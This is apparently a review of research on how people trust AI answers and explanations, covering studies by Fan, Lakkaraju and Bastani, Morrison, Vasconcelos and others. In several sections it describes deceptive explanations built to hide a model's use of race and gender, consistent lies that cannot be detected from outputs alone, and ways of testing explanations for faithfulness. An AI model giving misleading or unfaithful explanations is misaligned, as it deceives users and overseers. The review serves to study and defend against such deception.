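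The ten lowest-ranked combinations all used equations or proofs, which appeared only in questions on mathematics and logic. People trusted wrong answers in those subjects much less than right ones anyway, so the low rankings may reflect the subject more than the style. The exact order is also partly due to chance. With 126 possible combinations, each had about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average. An average of 45 ratings has a standard error of nearly 0.3 points, and the comparison with right answers adds more uncertainty.

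It is also unclear whether citations affect deferential people more. Fan and colleagues could have tested this by adding a short deference questionnaire, since their participants already saw explanations with and without citations.

### Difficulty and subject

Trust in wrong answers depended heavily on the question. Fan and colleagues had a language model rate each question's difficulty, then compared easy, medium and hard questions.

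| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
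| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

People usually noticed a problem with wrong answers to easy questions, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Not knowing the answer would explain trusting both equally, but not trusting wrong answers more. The reason may be that writers of multiple-choice tests make the wrong options tempting, while the right answer to a hard question may be surprising.

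Fan and colleagues attribute the differences between subjects to a contrast between fact and logic. They suggest that an explanation can sound authoritative in medicine or business because those subjects are full of facts, whereas people notice faulty reasoning in mathematics or law. Politics and history don't fit this account well, because they also involve plenty of facts, yet people told right answers from wrong ones better there than in any other subject. Participants may simply have known more history than medicine, or the history questions may have been easier. Fan and colleagues analyse subject and difficulty separately, so their results can't settle this.

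### Education and age

Fan and colleagues conclude that less educated and younger people are among the most vulnerable. Their figures suggest a different interpretation.

| Group | People | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 38 | 4.37 | 4.63 | −0.26 |
| Some college or associate degree | 73 | 4.54 | 4.73 | −0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 52 | 4.38 | 4.94 | −0.56 |
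| Master's degree | 35 | 4.38 | 4.97 | −0.59 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 7 | 4.34 | 4.85 | −0.51 |
| Aged 18–24 | 84 | 4.49 | 4.63 | −0.14 |
| Aged 25–34 | 39 | 4.42 | 4.93 | −0.51 |
| Aged 35–44 | 30 | 4.09 | 4.57 | −0.48 |
| Aged 45–54 | 25 | 4.49 | 5.09 | −0.60 |
| Aged 55–64 | 22 | 4.75 | 5.32 | −0.57 |
| Aged 65 or older | 5 | 3.87 | 4.94 | −1.07 |

People who had finished only high school trusted wrong answers no more than people with a bachelor's or master's degree did. The groups differed mainly in how much they trusted right answers. People with at least a bachelor's degree rated right answers about 0.25 points higher than people without one, and wrong answers about 0.1 points lower. Education was therefore associated with being better at recognising good answers, but there is little evidence here that it made people more resistant to bad ones.

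The results for age are similar. People aged 18 to 24 had the smallest gap between their trust in right and wrong answers, mostly because they rated right answers lower than nearly all the older groups did. People aged 55 to 64 trusted wrong answers most, although Fan and colleagues describe older users as the most sceptical. The oldest group trusted wrong answers least, but it had only five members.

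The age and education findings may not be separate. The sample included students, and a current undergraduate would probably be under 25 and choose "some college" on the form. Fan and colleagues compared age groups and education groups one at a time, so these students could be responsible for both results. Students might also have taken less care or been less willing to give high ratings.

The statistical tests have two further problems. Fan and colleagues tested whether each group's gap differed from zero, but not whether the gaps differed from one another. They also treated every rating as independent, although each person gave about 40. A rough calculation from their figures puts the difference between the two youngest groups at 0.37 points, or 2.8 standard errors. That would normally count as good evidence, but the calculation also treats the ratings as independent.

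Some people give higher ratings than others whatever the question, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings. As a result, 30 ratings from one person are only about as useful for estimating a group's average as one rating each from four people. This affects the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers less, because each person rated both, but the gap may also vary from person to person. The analyses of difficulty and of people's reasons for their ratings allowed for repeated ratings by the same person, but those of subject, education, age and initial trust did not.

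### Trust in AI before the experiment

Unlike Danry and colleagues, Fan and colleagues asked participants before the task how much they trusted AI, so the AI's answers could not have affected these reports.

| Trust in AI beforehand | Ratings of wrong answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trust | 144 | 4.61 | 5.78 | −1.17 |
| Some trust | 2,377 | 4.80 | 5.12 | −0.32 |
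| Neutral | 1,955 | 4.33 | 4.67 | −0.34 |
| Some distrust | 1,055 | 3.86 | 4.40 | −0.54 |
| Strong distrust | 128 | 3.65 | 3.60 | +0.05 |

Fan and colleagues call people with high initial trust the most vulnerable. This is roughly correct if vulnerability means trusting wrong answers, although people with some trust rated wrong answers higher than people with strong trust did. But people with strong trust were also best at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, and people with strong distrust didn't distinguish between them at all, so the ranking is nearly reversed if vulnerability means failing to tell right answers from wrong ones.

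The conflict arises because the gap ignores the overall level of trust. Someone who rates every answer 7 has a gap of zero, and so does someone who rates every answer 1. The first person would accept every error, while the second would reject every error along with all the good advice. It is therefore better to compare groups' trust in wrong and right answers separately.

Fan and colleagues also interpret the same pattern in opposite ways. They call it resistance when people with degrees trust wrong answers much less than right ones. But when people with strong initial trust do the same, they count it as a sign of vulnerability, saying that misleading explanations have undermined these people's trust. Lower trust in a wrong answer is desirable in either group.

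The groups with the strongest views are too small to rank. Each participant gave up to 30 ratings, so the 144 ratings from people with strong trust must come from about five participants. In the analysis of familiarity with AI, the "not familiar at all" group probably consisted of one person, since it contributed only 28 ratings of wrong answers and ten of right ones. The groups who were slightly, moderately or very familiar with AI were much larger, and their average trust in wrong answers was between 4.31 and 4.46.

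The comparison between people with some trust in AI and people with some distrust is more reliable. Those with some trust rated wrong answers 0.94 points higher, a difference too large to attribute to chance even after a rough correction for repeated ratings. They also rated right answers 0.72 points higher. So people who trust AI seem to trust its answers more, whether or not the answers are correct. This is expected, because the questionnaire and the task both measure trust in AI.

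But explanations don't seem to mislead these people more than others. In the headline experiment, a deceptive explanation increased belief in false headlines by about the same amount however much a person trusted AI. Trust in AI therefore probably predicts who will follow a wrong answer better than it predicts who will be swayed by the reasons given for it.

### How trust changes after errors

Trust in AI would be less of a risk if people lost it when the AI made errors, but in Fan and colleagues' experiment they hardly did, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the session. At least 62% of participants gave the same answer about their trust in AI before and after. Another 10.1% moved from some trust to neutral, and 10.9% moved from neutral to some trust. Participants don't seem to have learned which answers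 were wrong, so many may not have realised how often the AI was wrong.

Fan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that repeatedly detecting errors erodes trust. Trust in the next answer averaged 4.1 after one detected error and about 2 after ten in a row. But they count an error as detected if the participant rated a wrong answer 3 or less. Someone who has just given ten low ratings probably tends to give low ratings, so their next one is likely to be low even if their trust never changed.

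They also report that trust rose above 5.8 after ten right answers in a row. But each participant saw only ten right answers, scattered at random among 40 questions, so all ten would almost never come in a row. Presumably these were runs of high ratings, which have the same problem.

In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who said they had received deceptive responses. "Deceptive" had a broad meaning here. The most common complaint was oversimplification, which 54% reported, while only 16% reported fabricated stories. Afterwards, 54.1% continued to use ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

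Even these figures may understate how many people give up on a chatbot, since the survey included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. It also left out everyone ChatGPT had misled without their noticing, the group most relevant here. The survey was done by early 2024, when chatbots were less capable and less familiar, so the percentages may have changed.

Users aged 18 to 24 and people who knew more about language models were more likely than others to continue, and women were more likely than men to cut back. Zhan and colleagues treat all three differences as statistically significant, but they had set a threshold of 0.005 to allow for multiple tests. The p-value for age was 0.005, right at the threshold, and the p-values for gender and knowledge were 0.006, just above it.

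Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 of the respondents and found that people became more cautious after noticing deceptive information, though some came to trust ChatGPT more as they discovered its advantages. Using a chatbot less reduces how often it can mislead someone, but it doesn't necessarily make that person better at judging its explanations. The survey didn't test whether it does.

### Personality

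Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to new experiences and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions). If one of these traits made people easier to mislead, designers could adapt explanations to the user, but researchers have so far found few consistent effects.

For *Explain it Like I'm Me* (2025), Khadar, Timma and colleagues had 149 people in the United States judge from census data whether each of eight individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first took a 44-question personality test. They then judged the eight cases alone, and again with an AI's prediction and SHAP scores. The AI was right about four of the eight.

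No personality trait had a significant effect in Khadar and colleagues' main analyses, which assumed straight-line relationships. The researchers then tried more flexible models and found some effects. For instance, as conscientiousness increased, the change in people's confidence in their own judgements when they had the AI's help rose, dipped and rose again. The effect of neuroticism on changes in trust depended on how many hours a person had spent working with machine learning. The researchers present these results as exploratory. They tested many traits, alone and in combination with experience, against five outcomes, so a few significant results could easily appear by chance.

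None of the significant personality effects were on inappropriate reliance, the outcome closest to being misled. This measure combined two errors: abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and failing to adopt the AI's right one. A general tendency to follow advice would increase the first error and reduce the second, so it might not show up in the total. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether personality affects responses to misleading explanations, because it used ordinary SHAP scores and had no group that saw predictions without explanations.

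Khadar and colleagues set out to check a similar result from *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* by Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), which also had 149 participants. Those participants reviewed online comments that an AI had classified as toxic or not, with the most influential words highlighted. Only age and openness were related to how well people understood the system, and older and more open participants understood it slightly less. No combination of traits significantly predicted trust. Understanding how a classifier works is a different skill from spotting its errors, so the age result need not contradict Fan and colleagues, whose youngest participants were worst at telling right answers from wrong ones.

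Neither study measured deference to authority. The closest trait was agreeableness, which Khadar and colleagues describe as a tendency to cooperate and trust. In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, more agreeable people reported somewhat more trust in the AI, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Agreeableness is also a poor substitute for deference, because someone can be kind without believing what officials say.

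An earlier workshop paper, *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Akter and colleagues, 2024), did include answers without explanations. About 225 people saw 60 blurred photographs that a simulated AI had labelled. One group saw only the labels, another also saw placebic explanations ("a trophy because it looks like a trophy"), and a third saw meaningful explanations that described the object's features. Twelve of the labels were wrong, and the third group saw plausible reasons for them. For example, a blurred trophy might be called a medal because it was circular, gold and hanging from a ribbon.

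People who were more neurotic or less comfortable with technology agreed with the AI more when it gave no explanation. Each additional point of neuroticism reduced agreement with explained labels by 0.13 to 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, compared with unexplained labels. Meaningful and placebic explanations had about the same effect, so these people may have been reacting more to the extra text than to its content. Conscientiousness made no detectable difference, though one might expect conscientious people to examine reasons more carefully.

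Pias and colleagues recommend withholding explanations from people who are high in neuroticism and uncomfortable with technology, to help them work with AI. But they did not analyse right and wrong labels separately. Withholding explanations would help if the explanations made neurotic people reject mainly right labels, but it would remove a protection if they made these people more suspicious of the 12 wrong ones.

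## Do domain experts resist misleading explanations better than novices?

A lung specialist who read ChatGPT Health's advice to the asthma patient would know that high blood carbon dioxide is dangerous even in someone who can speak in full sentences, but the patient probably wouldn't. Experts can check an AI's reasons against what they already know, while novices may have little else to go on. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they said they had relied on their own knowledge.

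Experts should end up with fewer wrong answers in their own field, but this may be only because they start with better ones. There is little evidence that an explanation sways them less than it sways novices. Researchers have also studied experts much less. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices and only two recruited people with experience of the subject or of AI.

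### A lie that only knowledge can expose

Schneider and colleagues prove that some lies can't be detected without knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and someone reverses every answer before passing it on. Each photograph of a cat arrives with the answer "dog" and the reasons the model would give for calling it a dog. According to the theorem, a person who has only the photographs, the answers and the reasons can't discover the lie.

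The proof compares the liar with a hypothetical honest model, trained on the same photographs but with labels from people who use "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs. This model reports its answers truthfully, yet its answers and reasons always match the liar's, so no test of the output alone can tell the two apart. Someone who knows what a cat is, however, can expose the lie with a single photograph.

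A patient without medical knowledge would be in a similar position if a health service consistently described a dangerous symptom as harmless. Reading more of its explanations wouldn't help, because they would all agree with one another.

The theorem applies to consistent lies. If someone reversed only a few answers, an observer might notice two nearly identical photographs with different labels. The theorem shows that some knowledge of the subject is necessary to expose a consistent lie, but not that such knowledge is enough to expose other lies.

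Schneider and colleagues also prove that one kind of deception can be detected without knowing the subject. If a hiring model accepts one of two applicants who differ only in gender and rejects the other, then gender affected the decision, even if the explanations leave it out. An observer has to see both decisions to detect this, and a rejected applicant usually sees only one.

### Why experts may still be misled

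Experts may know the subject but not the model, so they can fail to notice when an explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer. They may also skim an explanation and miss a flaw they would otherwise have noticed. An explanation may also convince experts because it follows the reasoning of their own field.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) exploited that last weakness. They recruited 47 law students who said they knew how American courts decide on bail. The students first marked which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should ignore. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

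Next, they asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, which were also sets of if-then rules.

| What the students saw | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules, including race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
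| An explanation with none of these four facts | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

The two misleading explanations gave the same prediction as the model in at least 97% of cases, so comparing predictions would have done little to expose them. They could match the model this closely because other facts about a defendant correlate with race, and rules based on those facts can reproduce decisions based on race.

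With only about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could be due to chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large for that. The students' views on bail didn't protect them from being misled, and the researchers even used those views to decide what to put in the explanation. But the study had no novices for comparison, and people with no legal training might object just as strongly to the use of race and gender and miss the same omission. The students also judged the model as a whole and never decided a case.

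The remaining six students could question the system, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six students are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense because they could ask about what the misleading explanations left out.

### False explanations in bird identification

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) directly compared experts and non-experts. Its 136 participants identified birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation, either of which could be wrong. In an example from the same team's workshop paper, *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, the AI correctly identified a cerulean warbler but wrongly described it as having a white belly and a grey head.

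Morrison and colleagues expected experts to have an advantage because they know facts the AI's answer doesn't mention, such as where a species lives, when it migrates, and how males differ from females. The results seem to support this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, particularly among non-experts. This is the best evidence that experts resist false explanations better than non-experts do.

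However, the experiment compared incorrect explanations with correct ones, not with answers alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts identify 60% of birds with an answer alone, 70% with a correct explanation and 58% with an incorrect one, while experts identify 80%, 82% and 78%. The gap between correct and incorrect explanations is 12 points for non-experts and four for experts, but an incorrect explanation lowers accuracy by only two points in both groups. The gap is wider for non-experts because correct explanations help them more. The architecture experiment showed a similar pattern.

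The later *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), which also considers cognitive style, has the same six authors, bird task, two-step procedure and number of participants (136). Its data probably come from the same people, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Studies of clinicians have mostly tested the effect of wrong advice rather than false explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure, judging whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions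 alone.

Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had made systematically biased. The explanations highlighted what each model had used, so those for the biased models openly showed irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the paper (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4% over baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3% when they saw biased predictions, and adding explanations did not restore it.

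These explanations were accurate accounts of a bad model, so clinicians could have used them as a warning. They presumably knew that weak bones are not a sign of pneumonia, but they may not have looked closely, or may not have realised what it meant for the model to rely on weak bones. Either way, the explanations did not protect them, despite their medical knowledge. But the experiment doesn't show that explanations made the errors worse, and since it included no laypeople, it can't show whether clinicians resisted better than novices would have.

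Other medical experiments leave the same gap. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw explanations. The last increase was not statistically significant, and these averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

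Novices sometimes benefit from the explanation of a wrong answer. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople interpreted radiology reports with help from an AI. When both they and the AI had been wrong, people moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation. The explanation may have revealed the AI's mistake. But people who start with a wrong answer can only stay wrong or improve, so some would probably have improved just by thinking again.

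### Estate agents who learned from explanations

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied 153 professionals from the German property industry. They first estimated how three features of a flat affected its price per square metre: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. They then priced eight flats, either alone, with AI predictions, or with AI predictions and explanations. The explanations were genuine SHAP scores, which showed in euros how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Afterwards, the professionals estimated each feature's effect again without help.

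Explanations changed what the professionals believed, but predictions alone did not. Professionals who saw only predictions shifted their estimates by an average of €165, compared with €166 among people who had worked alone. Those who saw explanations shifted theirs by an average of €299, towards the SHAP scores.

Many of these beliefs weren't firm to begin with, though. The professionals who later saw explanations had reported low confidence in about two-thirds of their first estimates. Even someone who knows a lot about property may have no view on how Green voters affect prices.

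Confident professionals gave more weight to explanations that pointed in the same direction as their first estimate. Each euro in the SHAP score moved their final estimate by about 45 cents when the directions matched and by about 15 cents when they were opposite. Among less confident professionals, agreement made no clear difference.

Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But doubting an explanation that contradicts long experience can be sensible, and it would protect an expert from many false explanations. Explanations that agree with an expert's mistake are more dangerous. An estate agent who already overvalues balconies would be especially likely to accept a false explanation that also overstates their value.

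The professionals also applied what they had learned to Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. For a flat in a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations estimated an average of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €5,141 among those who had seen only predictions. For a flat in a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600. These averages come from small groups because each person priced only one flat there. Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, so the explanations changed the professionals' judgement but were not shown to mislead them.

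In a separate experiment, genuine explanations led laypeople to worse decisions. Bauer and colleagues had 607 people decide, based on ten personal traits, whether to invest money with strangers who might not repay them. People made the more profitable choice in 63.1% of decisions when they saw only the AI's predictions, compared with 57.5% when they also saw explanations. A similar gap remained after the AI was removed (62.7% against 56.5%).

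Participants already suspected that very competitive people wouldn't repay. When the explanations supported this suspicion, participants gave competitiveness too much weight and turned down even competitive borrowers who the AI predicted would repay. We can't conclude that laypeople are easier to mislead than estate agents, because the two groups did different tasks.

### Tutors and written reasons

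In the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people, recruited online, judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Good praise mentions the student's effort, so "good job" alone is too vague. A 2023 version of GPT-4 judged each case too. In one condition it gave only its verdict, and in the others it also highlighted the relevant words, wrote out its reasons or did both. The researchers didn't falsify any of GPT-4's output.

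Each person judged 20 cases under every condition, and the AI was wrong about four of them. This is how often people gave the wrong answer in those four cases:

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Verdict alone | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict with highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict with both | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Tutors made fewer errors than non-tutors whenever they saw a wrong verdict, but the difference was not statistically significant with written reasons alone. A wrong verdict with no explanation raised the error rate by 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors. By a rough calculation, the gap between those increases could be due to chance.

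Written reasons raised tutors' error rate by 7.7 points and non-tutors' by 4.5, averaged over the conditions with and without highlighting. Chen and colleagues found that written reasons increased errors overall, but didn't report whether the increase differed between the groups. If we treat each person's results under different conditions as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from an increase about six points smaller for tutors to one about 12 points larger, so tutors could be either somewhat harder or somewhat easier to sway.

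Tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts than non-tutors, but they also rejected more right ones. When the AI gave only a verdict, tutors accepted 79.4% of right verdicts and 66.0% of wrong ones, compared with 86.6% and 75.5% among non-tutors. Tutors followed the AI less in general and were hardly better at telling when it was wrong. With the AI right 80% of the time, following it more often made non-tutors more accurate across the whole experiment. At these acceptance rates, tutors would have been more accurate only if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time.

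The tutors' expertise at this task is also doubtful. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for non-tutors, perhaps because everyone had first taken a short course on effective praise. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 against 39, so their scepticism may have had nothing to do with tutoring.

### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

Domain knowledge helps people recognise bad advice, such as a mistaken recommendation about asthma. Knowing how AI models work is more useful for finding out whether the reasons a model gives for its advice are the real ones.

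Schneider and colleagues describe a check for unfaithful explanations that requires some knowledge of the model but none of the subject. An investigator collects a system's inputs and decisions, trains several similar models to imitate them, and compares the explanations from the system and the imitations. The system's explanations may be unfaithful if they differ from the imitations' explanations far more than those differ from one another. The check would not expose the person who reversed cats and dogs, because the imitations would learn the reversed labels too.

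Few users could carry out such a check, and using a chatbot every day doesn't teach anyone how. Survey questions about familiarity with AI mostly measure experience as a user. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, such familiarity made little difference to how much people trusted wrong answers.

Experts in a subject may also have a different attitude to AI than novices. Morrison and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which better chess players trusted an AI less, but also a manufacturing study in which more expert practitioners accepted explanations more readily. Experts who distrust AI will accept fewer misleading explanations, but they will also accept fewer good ones, as the tutors did.

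Another difficulty is that researchers identify experts in different ways. Lakkaraju and Bastani relied on law students' own reports of their knowledge. Chen and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues used occupation. The survey in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* asked physicians for their years of experience in medicine and in radiology. None of these methods establishes how well someone can do the experimental task. Measuring that requires testing them without AI.

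Self-ratings are an especially risky way to measure expertise. If people who overrate their knowledge are easier to mislead, as results from the main experiment tentatively suggest, a study that relies on self-ratings could wrongly find that expertise makes people easier to mislead.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied how familiar the material was. Their 96 participants saw an AI's classifications of handwritten digits, explained with examples. The digits were either familiar or from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Familiarity strongly affected how quickly people responded and, for both right and wrong classifications, how correct and helpful they found the explanations.

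This method avoids comparing young tutors with older strangers. However, someone who has never seen Kannada digits knows less about them than most patients know about asthma. The experiment also measured people's opinions of the explanations more than their reliance on the AI.

### Do experts start ahead, or are they harder to sway?

An experiment that answers this question needs experts and novices doing the same task, and a group that sees the AI's answers without explanations. To study deceptive explanations, it also needs false ones. None of the main studies has all three.

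| Study | Experts | Novices on the same task? | Bare AI answers? | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Law students | No | No | Designed to mislead |
| Morrison and colleagues | People who know birds | Yes | No | Some false, some correct |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | No | Yes | Genuine, some from biased models |
| Bauer and colleagues | Property professionals | No | Yes | Genuine |
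| Chen and colleagues | Tutors | Yes | Yes | Genuine, some for wrong answers |

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* has a design that could help fill the gap. In ten cases, clinicians chose a dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw the same dose with a false explanation. The researchers made these explanations by shuffling which factors had which effects, and didn't tell the clinicians. Repeating the steps with medical students would show whether false explanations sway them more than they sway specialists. But experts also checked that the explanations didn't fit even a rare real patient, which probably made them easier to spot than plausible false explanations.

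So far, experts' advantage seems more likely to come from starting with better answers than from being swayed less by explanations. People who know a subject make fewer errors of their own, and in the tutoring experiment the more sceptical group rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts. But written explanations swayed the tutors about as much as they swayed everyone else, and the property professionals changed their beliefs only when they saw explanations. The bird experiment is the main evidence that experts are also harder to sway, but it can't separate the harm of false explanations from the help of correct ones.

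## Are people easier to mislead on harder tasks?

People accept more wrong AI answers on harder tasks, even when the AI gives no explanation. It is unclear whether misleading explanations add more errors on harder tasks than on easier ones. They may add fewer, because people who can't judge an answer may accept it before reading the explanation.

"Hard" can mean that a task has many steps, that its subject is unfamiliar, or that its answer takes a lot of work to check. Solving a large maze takes many steps, but anyone can check a solution by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. A question about how many elevators a building has requires no reasoning, but few people know the answer. The asthma patient's question is short, but its subject is unfamiliar to him, and checking the answer properly would take a doctor and a blood test. Familiarity also varies from person to person,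 so a study meant to measure the effect of difficulty can end up measuring the effect of expertise.

In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) asked 258 people to plan trips with an AI's help. The tasks varied in how much information they involved and how unpredictable their outcomes were, since a traveller can check a timetable but not next week's traffic. When tasks were complex and uncertain, people relied on the AI more, and less appropriately. Their trust in the AI did not change, so greater trust doesn't seem to explain why they relied on it more.

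### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account that would explain this. They argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, though not always a conscious one. People compare the effort of engaging with a task, by solving it themselves or verifying the AI's answer, with what they would gain from being right. If the effort is too great, they go along with the AI. Put as a formula, a person checks when

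$$p \times d \times v > c$$

where $p$ is how likely the person thinks it is that the AI is wrong, $d$ is the share of errors that a check would catch, $v$ is the value of avoiding an error, and $c$ is the cost of checking. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of errors a check catches | 90% | 40% |
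| Value of an avoided error | 10 points | 10 points |
| Expected gain from checking | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Cost of checking | 1 point | 4 points |
| Does checking pay? | Yes | No |

The AI is no more reliable on the harder task, and the person doesn't trust it more. Checking has simply become a bad bargain.

A misleading explanation can stop people from checking by making an error seem less likely. If plausible reasons lower the perceived chance of an error from 20% to 10%, a check on the easier task is worth only 0.9 points and is no longer worthwhile. People can also mistake reading an explanation for an easy way to check the answer. Suppose a reader gives up half a point to read the reasons and expects this to reveal half of all errors. On the harder task, reading then seems worth 1 point, which makes it look much better than the real check. But reasons that a system produced to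 support its answer may reveal no errors, in which case the reader only becomes more confident.

In this example, a misleading explanation adds errors only on the easier task. If everyone who skips the real check follows the AI, people who see only the AI's answers accept 10% of its wrong ones on the easier task and all of them on the harder one. If a misleading explanation stops people from checking, they accept every wrong answer on both tasks, which adds 90 errors per 100 wrong answers on the easier task and none on the harder one.

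The contrast would be smaller in practice. People differ in how much they mind effort, and some reject an answer they can't check, so an explanation could still change what some people decide. Still, the account gives no general reason to expect misleading explanations to do more harm on harder tasks. They should matter most where checking is barely worth the effort.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and in most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

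| Experiment | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze; highlighted path or no explanation | Without a path, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path reduced it on hard mazes. |
| 2 | 170 | Path highlighted or written out ("left, up, right") | Over-reliance was lower with highlighting, on both medium and hard mazes. |
| 3 | 31 | How plainly the path showed an error | Over-reliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. |
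| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus. |
| 5 | 76 | Size of maze; type of explanation | People gave up more pay to get an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for highlighting than for written directions. |

In the first experiment, when people saw only a suggested exit and no explanation, the same people accepted many more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. This is the experiment's clearest result about difficulty.

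The results for explanations are less certain. On hard mazes, the estimated benefit of the highlighted path was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76. If this is on the logistic scale, as it appears to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times higher without the path. The estimates for easy and medium mazes were 0.16 and 0.92, and both intervals included zero. The benefit seems to grow with the size of the maze, as Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted, but they didn't test whether it differed between sizes. By a rough calculation, the difference between hard and easy mazes is 1.6, with an interval from −0.6 to 3.7, so it could be due to chance. The easy mazes also left little room for improvement, because the researchers had kept only those that all six testers solved. The fourth experiment did find the benefit on hard mazes again, with new participants.

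Written directions made no detectable difference compared with no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. Following a long list of turns through a maze is nearly as much work as solving it, so people may have ignored the list. The mere presence of an explanation also didn't make them more trusting, as it might have if they had taken it as a sign that the AI was competent.

None of these explanations was misleading in the sense used here. Anyone who follows a highlighted path through a wall can see that the AI is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately chose such explanations so that faulty explanations would not confuse the results. A misleading version might draw the path on a simplified map that left out the wall. People would have just as much reason to use this quick check on a hard maze, but it would reassure them that the wrong exit was right. These studies show that explanations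 can protect people on hard tasks by making errors easy to see, but the experiments did not include explanations that hide errors.

Most everyday explanations are also harder to check than a line on a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues use this to explain why explanations didn't reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments. Checking an AI's reasons for its answer to a reading question, for instance, can take as long as reading the passage. But they attribute one disappointing result to a task that was too easy and another to explanations that were too complicated. If both reasons are allowed, it is hard to think of a result that would count against their account. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring beforehand how much effort checking takes. In the fifth experiment, which suggests a way to do this, people chose between 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and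 a smaller, varying number for doing it with an explanation as well. They would give up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones.

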